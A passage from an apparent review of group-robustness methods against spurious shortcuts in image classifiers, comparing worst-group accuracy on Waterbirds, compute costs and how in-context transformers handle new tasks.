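| Reweighted groups | ResNet-50 | Group labels | Group labels | 87.6% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| Subsampled groups | ResNet-50 | Group labels | Group labels | 89.1% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| DFR without group labels | ResNet-50 | None | Average accuracy | 77.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
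| DFR, training images | ResNet-50 | Group labels | Group labels | 90.2% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| DFR, validation images | ResNet-50 | Group labels of validation images | Group labels | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Generated backgrounds | ResNet-50 | Group labels, prompts for land and water | Group labels | 92.5% | Yadav and colleagues |
| SPUME | ResNet-50 | Attributes from captions | Attributes from captions | 85.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
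| HSFM | ResNet-50 | No labels, but validation images that break the shortcut | Group labels | 93.1% | Parast and colleagues |
| Transformer trained on Waterbirds | DINOv2, frozen | Group labels | Test accuracy | 92.0% | Harutyunyan and colleagues |
| Transformer trained on iNaturalist | DINOv2, frozen | Planted shortcuts, group labels in the context | Accuracy on held-out categories | 92.2% | Harutyunyan and colleagues |

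The three ERM rows differ by 19 points even though they use the same method and the same kind of network, so the table cannot be read as a ranking. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings and picked the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. When they picked by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing the model than for training it. On Waterbirds, subsampling with group labels added only 3.6 points to an ERM network that they had already selected with group labels.

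SPUME reaches 85.9% without group labels, almost the same as the best ERM score, from a network that used them. For someone without group labels, the relevant comparisons are 66.4% for ERM and 77.4% for DFR.

The transformers benefit from DINOv2 features, on which even 1-NN scored higher than anything in the table. Their contexts also contained twice the usual share of minority images. This matters too, since ERM on these embeddings scored 84.2% with the whole training set but 88.5% with 512 images in those proportions. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose their Waterbirds models by test accuracy, but they report that choosing by validation accuracy made no significant difference.

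Recent comparisons don't settle how the methods rank, because they copy many of their scores from earlier papers. They also disagree on some scores, such as DDB's on Waterbirds, which Parast and colleagues list as 93.0% and Yadav and colleagues list as 88.4%. Five methods in the table score between 92.0% and 93.1%. The smallest test groups have 642 images, so the standard error of a score in that range is about one percentage point, and the order of those five is weak evidence of which is better.

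### Computing costs

DFR and HSFM both need very little compute once an ERM network exists. Parast and colleagues report that on Waterbirds HSFM takes 1.4 minutes, DFR 4 minutes and JTT 58 minutes, all on the same type of GPU. They took the times for DFR and JTT from an earlier paper. DFR only fits a small linear classifier, so it is probably slower than HSFM here because of the implementation.

Subsampling is also fast per pass through the data, taking 5 minutes compared with 39 for ERM and GroupDRO, averaged over four datasets. But small datasets need more passes. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled run took about 175 passes and the best GroupDRO run took 6, so subsampling processed more images in total, roughly 39,000 compared with 29,000.

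SPUME has to caption every image once. Zheng and colleagues estimate that training then takes about as long as ERM. DDB needs around an hour just to generate its images. Yadav and colleagues don't report a time, but they generated about 19,000 large images for Waterbirds.

The in-context transformer needs by far the most compute. One training run on Waterbirds took about 18 hours on an A100 GPU, and Harutyunyan and colleagues ran three learning rates five times each, or about 270 GPU hours for a single version of the method. Labelling can take much less time. At three seconds per image, a person could label the background of all 1,199 validation images in an hour. This only works if the person knows what the shortcut is and can see it.

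### Meeting a new task

The simpler methods handle one task at a time, so for every new task someone has to find the shortcut and then label groups, collect balanced images or write prompts. A learner trained on suitable episodes could, in principle, learn a new task from a few labelled examples without relying on the shortcut in them.

In an additional experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a transformer on contexts of 128 Waterbirds images with equal groups, and it scored 90.4%. The version with unbalanced contexts and balanced queries scored 90.0% with the same number of images, so balancing the contexts worked about as well as balancing the queries on the training task. But the first transformer needs balanced examples for any new task, which requires knowing the shortcut, while the second can use examples that haven't been balanced.

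Most of the episodic experiments don't test this advantage. SPUME, HSFM, CAML, MLDG and meta-IRM were tested on the same classes they were trained on, even where the backgrounds or styles were new. MetaCRL and O'PRIOR were tested on new tasks, but those tasks had no known shortcut that failed. RIME was trained on many tasks that shared one shortcut, and its tests reversed that shortcut.

The transformers trained on iNaturalist were tested on a new task with a new shortcut. They matched the simple methods on ordinary Waterbirds but failed on Waterbirds-severe, where GroupDRO still worked. FewSTAB would be a harder and more varied test, because every episode combines new classes with new shortcuts. The learners tested on it so far were trained on random episodes or on none, so their worse results don't show how much training on shortcut-breaking episodes could help.
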